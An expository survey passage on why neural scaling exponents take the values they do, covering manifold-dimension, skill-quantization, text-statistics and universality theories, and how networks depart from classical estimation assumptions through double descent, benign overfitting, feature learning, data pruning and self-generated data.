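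A formula with bends can describe a break after it has happened, but predicting a break is harder. Bryant and Liu fitted several formulas to the lower-compute runs in the Chinchilla data and tested them on the tenth of runs that used the most compute. A broken law with two bends typically missed the loss by about 7%, Chinchilla's formula by about 2%, and their own by 0.8%. The broken law was at a disadvantage because it had to combine model size, data and compute into one number. Even a 2% miss is about 0.04 nats, nearly as much as quadrupling Chinchilla's compute would have reduced its loss.

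When a new model has a higher loss than the curve predicts, *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists several possible causes that can be hard to tell apart over a short range: a skill the model will acquire later, a temporary shortage of data, a fault in training, or a limit on what that kind of model can represent. It proposes experiments to distinguish them. If longer training restores the old slope, the obstacle was temporary. If a different architecture does better on the same data, the limit was in the original model. If well-chosen architectures all level off at the same loss over a long enough range, irreducible loss becomes a more plausible explanation.

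## What sets the exponents of neural scaling laws?

The scaling exponents of language models are far below 1, the value parametric theory predicts, so either estimation theory is the wrong tool here or it needs a better description of the data. Several theories are based on the second possibility. Each derives the exponent from a property of the data that we could in principle measure, such as its dimension or the rarity of its patterns.

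### Where the classical exponent appears

Neural networks do show the classical exponent under some conditions. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) kept a network's size fixed and gave it far more examples than it had parameters. The loss approached the lowest value the network could reach, and the remaining gap shrank as 1/D, where D is the number of examples. They call this variance-limited scaling. For any setting of the parameters, the average loss on the training set differs from the true average by a random error with variance proportional to 1/D, and this error carries over to the trained network. Networks with about 1,000 parameters had exponents close to 1 across various architectures and datasets.

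When the resource we increase is the bottleneck, the exponent is usually below 1 and depends on the data. This happens, for example, when we add data to a small dataset used to train a very large network. Bahri and colleagues call this resolution-limited scaling and consider it closer to how developers train real networks. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that, in linear models, both kinds of scaling occur at once. The scarce resource has the resolution-limited exponent, and the plentiful one an exponent of 1. A developer with a small model and abundant text would therefore get the classical rate from more text, but only on the small part of the error that more text can still reduce.

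### The dimension of the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed that the lower exponent depends on how many ways the data can vary. Photographs of faces, for instance, differ mainly in features such as pose and lighting, so they lie near a surface, or manifold, whose dimension d is much lower than the number of pixels. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network divides this surface into small regions and fits a flat piece in each.

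A network with N parameters can fit about N regions, each with a width s of about N^(−1/d). A flat piece departs from a smooth function by about s², so the squared error is about s⁴, which gives

$$L-L_\infty\propto s^4=N^{-4/d}.$$

Cross-entropy has the same exponent, because a small error in the probabilities raises the loss by roughly the square of that error. Bahri and colleagues make a similar argument for data. The distance from a new point to the nearest of D random examples is about D^(−1/d), so they expect the exponent for data to be about 4/d as well. This is close to Charles Stone's classical rate for functions with two derivatives, 4/(4+d), but d is now the dimension of the surface instead of the number of measurements. The extra 4 in Stone's denominator accounts for noise, which the newer argument leaves out.

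Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on artificial data. A random "teacher" network labelled points using between 2 and 19 inputs, and "student" networks of different sizes learned to imitate it. Sharma and Kaplan estimated d by comparing each point's distances to its nearest neighbours in the trained students' internal representations. The exponents closely matched 4/d. The exponents for small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, also matched. For stronger classifiers on the same images, other researchers had found an exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8, which also fit the formula.

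Language models fit the theory less well. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, which implies a dimension d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They point out that 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, because a function with simple structure is easier to learn. For example, when the teacher added up three separate functions of three inputs each, the measured dimension was about nine, but the students improved as fast as if the dimension were three.

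The mismatch is larger if we allow for irreducible loss. The formula describes loss above the irreducible level, but the exponent of 0.076 comes from a fit that assumes no irreducible loss. Chinchilla's fit includes it, and the published parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a dimension of only about 12. The measured dimension is uncertain too. The method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions, and it gave a dimension of only about 7 when all the tokens came from a single passage. For text, the theory therefore implies little more than that the exponent is at least about 0.04, and Chinchilla's exponent is about eight times that.

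Bahri and colleagues also found the relationship "less clear" on standard image datasets. But they found signs that the inputs determine the exponent. Merging the 100 classes of another image set into broader categories left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to images strongly affected it.

### Many abrupt gains can make a smooth curve

A surface may be a poor description of text, which requires a model to learn a great many separate things. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, conjectured that exponents below one half require data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always something new to learn. To show how this could work, he studied a learner that only memorises. Each example is one item from an infinite list, and the learner labels an item correctly if it has seen it before. If item i comes up with probability θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is the probability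 that the next item is new:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\theta_i(1-\theta_i)^n.$$

Each term falls exponentially, but the terms for rare items fall very slowly. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, then θᵢ is proportional to i^(−(1+α)) for some positive α, and the terms add up to a power law with exponent α/(1+α). If the frequencies instead fall exponentially down the list, the learning curve has an exponent of 1.

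*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) applies a similar idea to neural networks. It supposes that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible skills and facts, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. The network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and learns each one after seeing enough examples of it.

Suppose, for instance, that the kth most common skill is the one needed in a fraction 0.383/k^1.5 of all examples, and that a model learns a skill once it has seen ten examples of it. The most common skill then accounts for 38% of examples and the hundredth for 0.04%. If every skill turns up exactly as often as expected, the model progresses like this:

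| Training examples | Skills learned | Share of examples that need an unlearned skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 22.6% |
| 10,000 | 52 | 10.6% |
| 100,000 | 244 | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,135 | 2.3% |

Each tenfold increase in data divides the last column by about 2.15, so the exponent is 1/3, even though the model learns each skill all at once. Each tenfold increase also adds more than four times as many new skills as the one before, but these skills are so rare that together they reduce the error by less.

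If the model needed 100 examples of each skill instead of ten, every row would take ten times the data, but the exponent would still be 1/3. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exponent does not depend on the number of examples required. Learning each skill from fewer examples would therefore save data without changing the rate at which returns diminish.

The spread of frequencies is essential. If 1,000 skills were all equally common, the expected error would follow an S-shaped curve, falling to 97% after 5,000 examples, 46% after 10,000 and 0.5% after 20,000. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes another S-shaped curve, for artificial data generated by a hierarchy of grammar-like rules. The number of examples needed to reach its steep part grows exponentially with the number of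 levels in the hierarchy.

Michaud and colleagues tested their theory on 500 parity problems, each with three hidden positions. The problems' frequencies followed Zipf's law with α = 0.4, so some came up far more often than others. The loss on each problem stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss followed a smooth power law. The theory predicted an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, but the experiment gave 0.45 because the networks learned rare problems faster than expected. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

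The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia models, without subtracting a floor. Their theory equates this exponent with α, so the frequency of the kth skill should fall as k^(−1.083). To test this prediction, they took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to depend on the same parameters. The sizes of the groups fell as k^(−1.24). They put the uncertainty in this exponent at 0.2 or more, and when they tried the method on parity problems with a true exponent of 1.4, it gave about 1.1. The measured 1.24 is therefore compatible with both 1.083 and the 1.34 that Chinchilla's parameter exponent implies.

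The theory also predicts that the data exponent is α/(1+α), which is 0.25 if α is 0.34. The published Chinchilla fit gives 0.28 and the replication gives 0.37. Michaud and colleagues consider results across studies too messy to support or contradict their model. They also found that loss on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes instead of in a single drop. They suggest that several skills contribute to each prediction, but concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

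In both the skills theory and the geometric theory, loss falls slowly because a long tail of small contributions remains. Bahri and colleagues analysed linear models, in which the error is a sum over independent directions in the data. If the variance along the ith direction falls as i^(−(1+α)), then D examples are enough to learn roughly the D most important directions, and the rest contribute an error of about D^(−α). If the data lie on a surface of low dimension d, the variances of a smooth problem fall quickly, which again gives an exponent proportional to 1/d.

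### Predicting the exponent from the text itself

These explanations assume a power law in the data to derive one in the loss, and nobody has reliably counted the skills that English text requires. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, instead predicted the exponent from two measurable statistics. They propose that more training text helps mainly by letting a model use words from further back in the text.

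Suppose one word makes another more likely n tokens later. A model can learn this only if it can distinguish the correlation from coincidence. For every pair of tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues took the probability that the two occur n tokens apart and subtracted the probability expected if they were unrelated. These differences form a matrix, and its largest singular value measures the strongest pattern of correlation at that distance. This value falls roughly as n^(−β).

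A model must estimate these correlations from its training text. If that text has P tokens, the square-root law applies and the estimates have random errors of order P^(−1/2). Correlations at distance n stand out from this noise only if n^(−β) is larger than about P^(−1/2). The greatest usable distance is therefore

$$n^*\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The second statistic is the conditional entropy Hₙ, which is the uncertainty about the next token that remains for someone who knows the true probabilities and can see the previous n tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches its limit H∞ as n^(−γ). If a model makes good use of everything within the distance n*, its excess loss is proportional to (n*)^(−γ). Substituting for n* gives

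$$L-H_\infty\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88. By the formula, doubling the usable distance takes 3.4 times the text and removes 20% of the excess loss. Halving the excess loss requires 8.4 times the distance, which takes about 43 times the text. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, halving the excess loss takes about 140 times the text.

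The 2 in the formula thus comes from the square-root law. Loss falls much more slowly than 1/√P because the correlations left to learn are increasingly weak and more distant tokens improve the prediction less. Estimation theory therefore gives an exponent far below the classical ones here, while every classical result still holds.

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated β by counting pairs of tokens. Most long sequences are too rare to count, so they estimated Hₙ from the losses of trained models that could see n previous tokens. Such a loss can't be lower than Hₙ, and for small n it levelled off as the training data grew. Their estimate of γ therefore depends on trained models, but γ describes how loss changes with context length, not with the amount of training data. Several kinds of model gave consistent results, including Mamba, which is not a transformer.

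They then trained models on different amounts of text and compared the observed exponents with the predictions. The ranges for the observed exponents are 95% confidence intervals, and those for the predictions are one standard error either side:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
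| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Observed, five smallest datasets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Observed, widest range fitted | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

This is a good match for a formula with no constants fitted to the learning curves. On TinyStories, the observed exponent falls towards the bottom of the predicted range as the fit includes larger datasets, though the theory predicts a departure once the usable distance approaches the longest context the model can process. The WikiText prediction is less precise, and its central value of γ comes from only the three shortest contexts.

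The theory also predicts that learning curves for different context lengths n will coincide when the amount of data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the curves did coincide almost exactly. An exception was a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with a β of about 0.65. Putting that value into the formula would give a data exponent of 0.25, but the model's actual exponent was compatible with the original prediction of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

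The formula assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within the usable distance. If it learned this too slowly, the speed of that learning would set the exponent instead. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, a GPT-2-style model did learn faster than the formula requires. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to learn too slowly and have worse exponents. Other designs might do better than the formula predicts. On artificial hierarchical data, convolutional networks have beaten the predicted rate by applying what they learn at one position to every other position.

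The models and corpora were small. The GPT-2-style models had between 98 million and 600 million parameters, and even the largest datasets gave a usable distance of only a few tens of tokens. Developers now train on trillions of tokens, with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. In WikiText, the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so we can't assume the formula holds at longer distances with the same β.

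We also can't compare these exponents directly with Chinchilla's 0.28, because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted power laws to the total loss without subtracting a floor, both for γ and for the observed data exponent. Subtracting one would raise both by similar proportions, so the agreement might still hold.

### Are the exponents the same for all data?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the details of the data hardly affect the exponents at all. They propose that current language models all follow

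$$L=L_0+\frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}}+\frac{c_m}{m}+\frac{c_\ell}{\ell},$$

where L₀ is the irreducible loss, D is the number of training tokens, m is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it) and ℓ is its number of layers. Only the coefficients, c, vary with the data and the design of the model.

The exponents for width, depth and data have separate explanations. A model represents more features than it has dimensions (m), so the features interfere with one another, by an amount that falls as 1/m. Its ℓ layers make similar small corrections, and their errors average out as 1/ℓ. The data exponent comes from softmax, the operation that turns a model's scores into probabilities. When the correct prediction is nearly certain, the training signal fades as the model approaches it, and the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time. In a single pass over the text, training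 time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the loss falls with data at about the same rate.

If this is right, loss falls slowly because training is slow, even if the text contains plenty of information, and estimation theory does not explain the data exponent. Liu and Gore suggest that, given enough good and varied text, developers could make further progress by taking more training steps, possibly on repeated data. Lovelace and colleagues measured harm from repetition, which limits how far developers could take this approach.

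The number of parameters is roughly proportional to m²ℓ. If width and depth grow together, it is proportional to m³, so the exponent for parameters is also 1/3. Dividing compute optimally then gives an exponent of 1/6 for compute. These values are close to the Chinchilla fits, which give 0.34 for parameters, 0.28 or 0.37 for data, and between 0.15 and 0.18 for compute. When Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary in four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37.

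Most of Liu and Gore's other fits fix the exponents in advance, so a good fit shows that the proposed values can describe the data, but other values might do so equally well. They also excluded runs with too little training. Barkeshli and colleagues' fits give data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, which suggests that the Chinchilla runs can't confirm a value of exactly 1/3. Liu and Gore call universality a hypothesis that needs more verification.

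They reconcile their 1/3 with the lower exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues by suggesting that the two theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its predictions over many tokens, and the statistics of the text set the exponent. Later, its predictions become sharply peaked, and softmax sets the exponent instead. The missing floor could also explain part of the difference. The experiments on TinyStories and WikiText don't settle whether exponents depend on the text, because the ranges for the two corpora are clearly separate for the smallest datasets but overlap in the widest fits.

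If the exponent for data is always 1/3, halving the data term always takes eight times as much data. A better training method that halves c_D has the same effect as an eightfold increase in data, but the next halving still takes eight times as much. Liu and Gore cite the example of Muon, a newer training algorithm that seems to speed up training by a constant factor and leave the exponent about the same. If the exponent depends on the text, choosing different text could change how quickly returns diminish.

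Power laws in loss can also arise from data that contain no power laws. Barkeshli and colleagues found them in models trained on random walks on graphs. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives them from barriers that a network must cross during training to reach a better solution. Suppose each extra unit of height makes barriers half as common and means they take four times as long to cross. The number of uncrossed barriers then halves whenever training time quadruples. This is a power law with exponent 0.5, even though the barrier heights follow an exponential distribution.

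A straight line on logarithmic axes is therefore weak evidence for any of these theories. To tell them apart, researchers could train the same models on corpora with clearly different values of γ/(2β), using a wide enough range of dataset sizes to estimate the floor. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicts that the exponents would differ across corpora, while Liu and Gore's predicts that they would all approach 1/3 for well-trained models.

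## Which assumptions of classical theory do neural networks break?

Low exponents may come from the data, but classical theorems also rely on assumptions about the learner and how it gets its data. They typically assume that the model has fewer parameters than there are training examples, that its features are fixed in advance, and that the examples are drawn at random from a source that never changes. Neural networks, or the people who train them, can break all of these assumptions. A theorem no longer applies when one of its assumptions is broken, but returns may still diminish, perhaps at another rate, so we have to check each case.

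### More parameters than examples

The classical formula for excess loss, d/(2n), assumes far more examples than parameters. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how far image classifiers are from meeting this condition. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. An Inception network with 1.65 million parameters learned all 50,000 random labels. Its accuracy on new images was 9.8%, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels without regularisation, the same network also fitted its training data perfectly, but it classified 85.8% of new images correctly. On the much larger ImageNet collection, another version of the network learned 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

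These results make a standard guarantee useless. The guarantee uses the Rademacher complexity of a family of rules, which measures how well the family can match coin flips:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right].$$

Each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and h(xᵢ) is rule h's answer for example i. If the value is near zero, no rule in the family can fit random labels well, so a low training error is good evidence of a low test error. If the value is near one, as Zhang and colleagues expect for these networks, some rule fits almost any labels, and the bound allows any test error.

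The experiment counts against the idea that training restricts the network to a small set of simple rules out of the many its parameters allow. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a learner restricted in that way would have had a high training error on random labels. Explicit regularisation doesn't explain the difference either, since adding weight decay only raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.8% to 86.0%.

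These results are consistent with the theorems, because worst-case theory has to allow for data with random labels, and the network learned nothing useful from such data. But the same network had a test error of 14% on one set of labels and 90% on another, so we can't calculate its error from its parameter count.

The language model Chinchilla, by contrast, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so by a simple count it meets the classical condition of having more examples than parameters. Its data term is still several times d/(2n) and falls much more slowly, so having more parameters than examples can't explain why its loss falls slowly.

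### When more data makes a fit worse

Test error can peak when a model has only just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) fitted models with increasing numbers of random features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could first fit every example exactly. With more features, the error fell again, below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent.

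Adding examples to a fixed model can produce the same peak. In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019), a learner estimates d weights from n examples with noise of variance σ². If several sets of weights fit the data equally well, it takes the smallest. When the true weights have a total squared size of 1, the excess squared error is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac nd\right)+\sigma^2\frac{n}{d-n}\ \ (n<d),\qquad \sigma^2\frac{d}{n-d}\ \ (n>d).$$

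With 1,000 weights and σ = 0.1, the formulas give:

| Examples | Excess squared error |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 |
| 20,000 | 0.0005 |

Going from 900 examples to 990 makes the error five times as large. Each example is a vector in 1,000 dimensions. The first is about 32 units long and points in a new direction, so the learner can fit a noise of 0.1 in its label by changing the weights by only 0.003. By the thousandth example, the earlier vectors cover every direction but one. The new vector extends only about one unit in that direction, so fitting the same noise takes a change of about 0.1, and often much more. Past the peak in error, near 1,000 examples, the learner can no longer fit all the noise and has to average it out. The error then approaches the classical rate, σ²d/n, and doubling the data from 10,000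 to 20,000 examples halves it.

Real networks can behave the same way. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found translation models that did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. Error peaked where the number of examples matched the largest number the training procedure could fit almost perfectly. That number depends on training time as well as model size, so error can also rise and fall again during a single run. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw more data hurt a model when they stopped training at the best moment, but they knew of no reason why it couldn't.

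According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), researchers had described double descent about three decades before it became a famous puzzle of deep learning. It may matter little in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models scale, and suggests that regularisation may be the reason.

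Regularisation matters when text is scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, every increase in size lowered the loss, which followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the number of parameters therefore roughly halves the part of the loss above 3.43, but no model trained this way gets below 3.43 without more text.

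Averaging the predictions of several models lowered that limit. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination, and they predict that the advantage will persist on larger datasets. If the advantage stays near fivefold, it reduces the text needed by a constant factor and leaves the exponent unchanged.

### How an exact fit to noise can do little harm

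A model that fits noisy labels exactly has also fitted all the noise, so it is surprising that it can predict well. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens for the linear model that fits its data exactly with the smallest weights.

Suppose the inputs vary strongly in ten directions, which determine the real pattern, and very weakly in a million others. The learner fits the noise in one label by putting a tiny weight on each weak direction, so that the contributions add up to the noise for that training example. For a new example, the contributions have effectively random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about 1/√1,000,000, or a thousandth, of the original noise. With 10,000 training examples, the leftovers from all the labels have a combined variance of 10,000 × 0.001², or 1%, of the variance of the noise in a single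 label.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that, apart from constant factors, the cost of noise in this setting is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R}\right).$$

Here k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of weak ones, which equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. In the example, the first term is 0.1% of σ² and the second is 1%. The weak directions must also have a small total variance compared with n, or the learner will spread the real pattern over them along with the noise.

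The expression is a lower bound on the expected error as well as an upper one, so we can use it to judge returns to data. The term k/n is the classical error from estimating k quantities, and millions of extra parameters don't remove it. The term n/R grows with the number of examples, so doubling the sample to 20,000 nearly doubles the total error from noise, from 1.1% to 2.05% of σ². This is the climb towards the peak of double descent. Avoiding it requires the number of weak directions to grow faster than the data. Even then, the error from noise can't fall faster than about 1/n.

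The conditions for benign overfitting are also narrow. If the data have infinitely many directions whose variances fall as a power of their rank, overfitting is benign only at the slowest rate that keeps the total variance finite. The power laws that Bahri and colleagues used to explain scaling exponents fall too quickly. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) adds that the result can change when the data don't follow a bell curve or when the size of the weights is measured differently. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes a middle case, tempered overfitting, in which the predictions are roughly right everywhere but the fitted noise clearly makes them worse.

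### Features that change during training

Much of the theory behind scaling exponents treats a network as linear regression on a fixed set of features. This is accurate for networks so wide that training barely changes their internal representations, a regime called lazy learning. Practical networks learn new features as they train, and their exponents have tended to be higher than theories of lazy learning predict.

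Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a simple network that can strengthen useful features during training. Suppose that with fixed features the loss falls as t^(−β), where t is the number of training steps, each on fresh data. A small β means a hard task. On hard tasks, the network keeps strengthening its features, which speeds up later learning. If the loss now falls as t^(−χ), the features grow in proportion to t^(1−χ), and t steps do the work that t^(2−χ) steps would have done with fixed features. The two descriptions of the loss have to agree, so

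$$\chi=\beta(2-\chi),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \chi=\frac{2\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

This holds only for β below 1. On easier tasks the features stop growing, and feature learning can reduce the loss by a constant factor but does not change the exponent.

| Exponent with fixed features, β | Exponent with feature learning | Training needed to halve the loss, fixed features | With feature learning |
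|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1,024 times | 45 times |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 10 times | 4.5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |

So feature learning can nearly double a very small exponent, which greatly reduces the resources needed for progress. But the result is still a power law, and on hard tasks its exponent stays below 1. The exponent for the number of parameters doesn't change at all, because a network in this model can strengthen its initial features but can't create new ones.

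Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on ordinary networks. When networks learned wavy functions on a circle, the exponents matched the predictions, and there was no improvement on tasks with β above 1. The formula also held for a million computer-generated images of handwritten digits. On five million small images resembling CIFAR-10, the loss followed the prediction at first and then fell faster, so the theory underestimates what some networks gain. The theory also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, whereas developers train language models with cross-entropy and more elaborate methods.

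A learner that learns additive structure can raise its exponent by far more than a factor of two, so near-doubling isn't a general limit either. The gain depends on what structure the data contain and whether the network learns it during training.

### Choosing which examples to learn from

Once a classifier has roughly located the boundary between two classes, most new randomly chosen examples lie far from it and add little information. A developer might be able to keep only the informative ones.

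In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed this for a perceptron learning from a teacher. They ranked a large pool of examples by distance from the boundary and trained on the closest. With random examples, the error falls as 1/n. If the fraction kept is fixed, say at a fifth, the error drops exponentially at first but then returns to the 1/n law. If the fraction shrinks as the pool grows, the error can keep falling at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. Each new example then supplies about one nat of information, however many came before.

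Selecting training examples from a larger pool removes the diminishing information per training example, but someone has to collect the pool. Suppose a pool contains a million random numbers between 0 and 1, each labelled by whether it is above a hidden cut-off. Only the closest number on each side of the cut-off matters, so a learner could discard the other 999,998 and still have an error of about one in a million. Halving that error takes a pool of about two million, so returns to the pool follow the same 1/n law as before.

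Selection therefore helps most when raw examples are plentiful but labels or computation are limited. For example, to find the cutoff between two classes in a pool of a million unlabelled numbers, a learner needs only about 20 labels if it always labels the middle number in the range where the cutoff could still be. Pretraining text needs no labels, so selecting it mainly saves computation. Selection can't make a shrinking supply of new text last longer unless the discarded text was useless or harmful.

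The exponential law also requires a nearly perfect ranking of examples. Sorscher and colleagues ranked examples with a partly trained perceptron and measured the angle between its decision boundary and the true one. At an angle of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further improvement, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Past these limits, error follows a power law again.

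In their experiments with image classifiers, error fell faster than a power law as the selected dataset grew, on three image collections and over the range they tested. On ImageNet they could discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, though most of the ten ranking methods they compared did poorly. The largest saving came from using a model already trained on a bigger collection, which needed only 10% of CIFAR-10 to match or beat its accuracy with the full dataset. When they started with little data, the best strategy reversed, and keeping the easy examples worked better than keeping the hard ones.

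*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods of this kind can't make error fall faster than a power law. When they keep about 30% of the data or less, performance drops sharply and improves little as the dataset grows. The exponential law depends on keeping ever smaller fractions, which is the range where these methods perform badly. Neither side's evidence settles what would happen with language models, since Sorscher and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

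### Data that a model makes for itself

The classical theorems also assume that all examples come from one fixed source. A model that generates its own training data changes the source whenever it improves. Whether the generated data adds anything depends on whether something outside the model checks it.

Without a check, the new data contain nothing about the world that wasn't in the old data. An ideal learner would gain nothing from them, but real learners can, because they leave some of the information in the old data unused. Kim and colleagues trained one language model to imitate another of the same size and design, and the imitator reached a lower loss than its teacher. They also trained a 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight such models, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage over a single model. These gains stop once the learner has extracted all the information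 in the original text.

A check can add more. In mathematics, a model can propose proofs, a program can verify every step, and the model can then train on the proofs that pass. As with AlphaZero's practice games, only an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from this. For a model that can't work out the answer in advance, the amount it learns from each verdict depends on how uncertain the verdict was:

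| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Information from one check | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 100 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 2 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 1.01 |

On a fixed list of problems, these returns must eventually diminish. As the model improves, most of its attempts succeed, so the verdicts become predictable. The remaining problems may be so hard that it almost never solves them, which leaves few correct proofs to train on.

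Training can keep each check informative by continually changing the problems. Self-play does this automatically, because an opponent that improves at the same rate keeps the result of each game uncertain. If we ignore draws, a game between equal players supplies one bit of information however strong they are. Mathematics has no such opponent, so someone or something has to keep supplying problems that are hard for the model but not beyond it. If that supply lasts, the information per check need not diminish, but harder problems may take more computation per attempt, which affects the returns to reinforcement learning.

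Checks also limit what a model can learn. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended question. Software tests can miss a bug, and training on code that passes them will then reward the bug. For most questions about history or medicine, no program can check an answer without new observations.

### Results that hold for every learner

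Some results need none of the four assumptions, including Majumdar's proof that average gains on a fixed set of tasks must eventually shrink. A larger model, better features, selected examples and self-generated proofs can bring those gains sooner but can't make them endless.

An ideal learner also never gets worse with more data. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, note that this holds for the lowest achievable worst-case error and for the lowest average error over a known range of problems. They also proved that in linear regression, if the inputs are normally distributed and vary equally in every direction, a learner that penalises large weights by the best amount has an expected error that never rises with more data, whatever the true weights are. But they found a counterexample with other inputs and uneven noise, so even the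 best penalty of this kind doesn't always prevent more data from making a practical learner worse.

The square-root law still holds too, for any quantity we can learn about only through independent observations. Suppose a new drug helps half of all patients, and the only evidence is a trial of 100 people. The typical error of the estimated success rate is five percentage points, and halving it takes 400 people. A larger network doesn't reduce this error, because it doesn't add patients to the trial. If we can't tell the patients apart, better features and selecting among patients don't help either. A model can generate a million imaginary patients, but their responses will only reflect the model's existing predictions. Results for similar drugs could improve the estimate, as shrinkage did for the baseball players, but they help less as the trial grows.

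## Does estimation theory say anything about compute?

Sample-size theorems count examples and leave out computation. The square-root law, for instance, determines how many patients a drug trial needs, but not how much arithmetic it takes to analyse the results. Two learners that need the same number of examples can need very different amounts of computation. In the parity problem with strings of 100 bits, about 100 examples are enough to identify the hidden positions. A learner that tests every possible set of positions has about 10³⁰ sets to test. A learner that treats the same examples as simultaneous equations and eliminates the unknowns one by one needs at most about a million operations.

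The theorems do imply one weak limit on compute, because a learner needs at least one operation to read each example. If dividing an error by k takes k² times as many examples, the minimum compute also grows as k². A steeper law requires another premise about the learner.

### The fourth-power argument

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) adds the premise that neural networks work best with more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data. The typical error falls no faster than 1/√n, so dividing it by k takes at least k² times as many examples and parameters. Training compute is proportional to the number of examples times the number of parameters, so it grows at least as fast as k⁴. Halving the error therefore takes at least 16 times the compute, and reducing it tenfold takes at least 10,000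 times.

In ordinary linear regression, the typical error is about √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. If d grows in proportion to n, as the argument assumes, this error never falls, and the argument would fail without regularisation, which Thompson and colleagues rely on. The lasso, a regression method that sets most weights to zero, has an error of about √(s log d / n), where s is the number of features that matter. If s is fixed, d can grow in proportion to n and the error still falls almost as fast as 1/√n.

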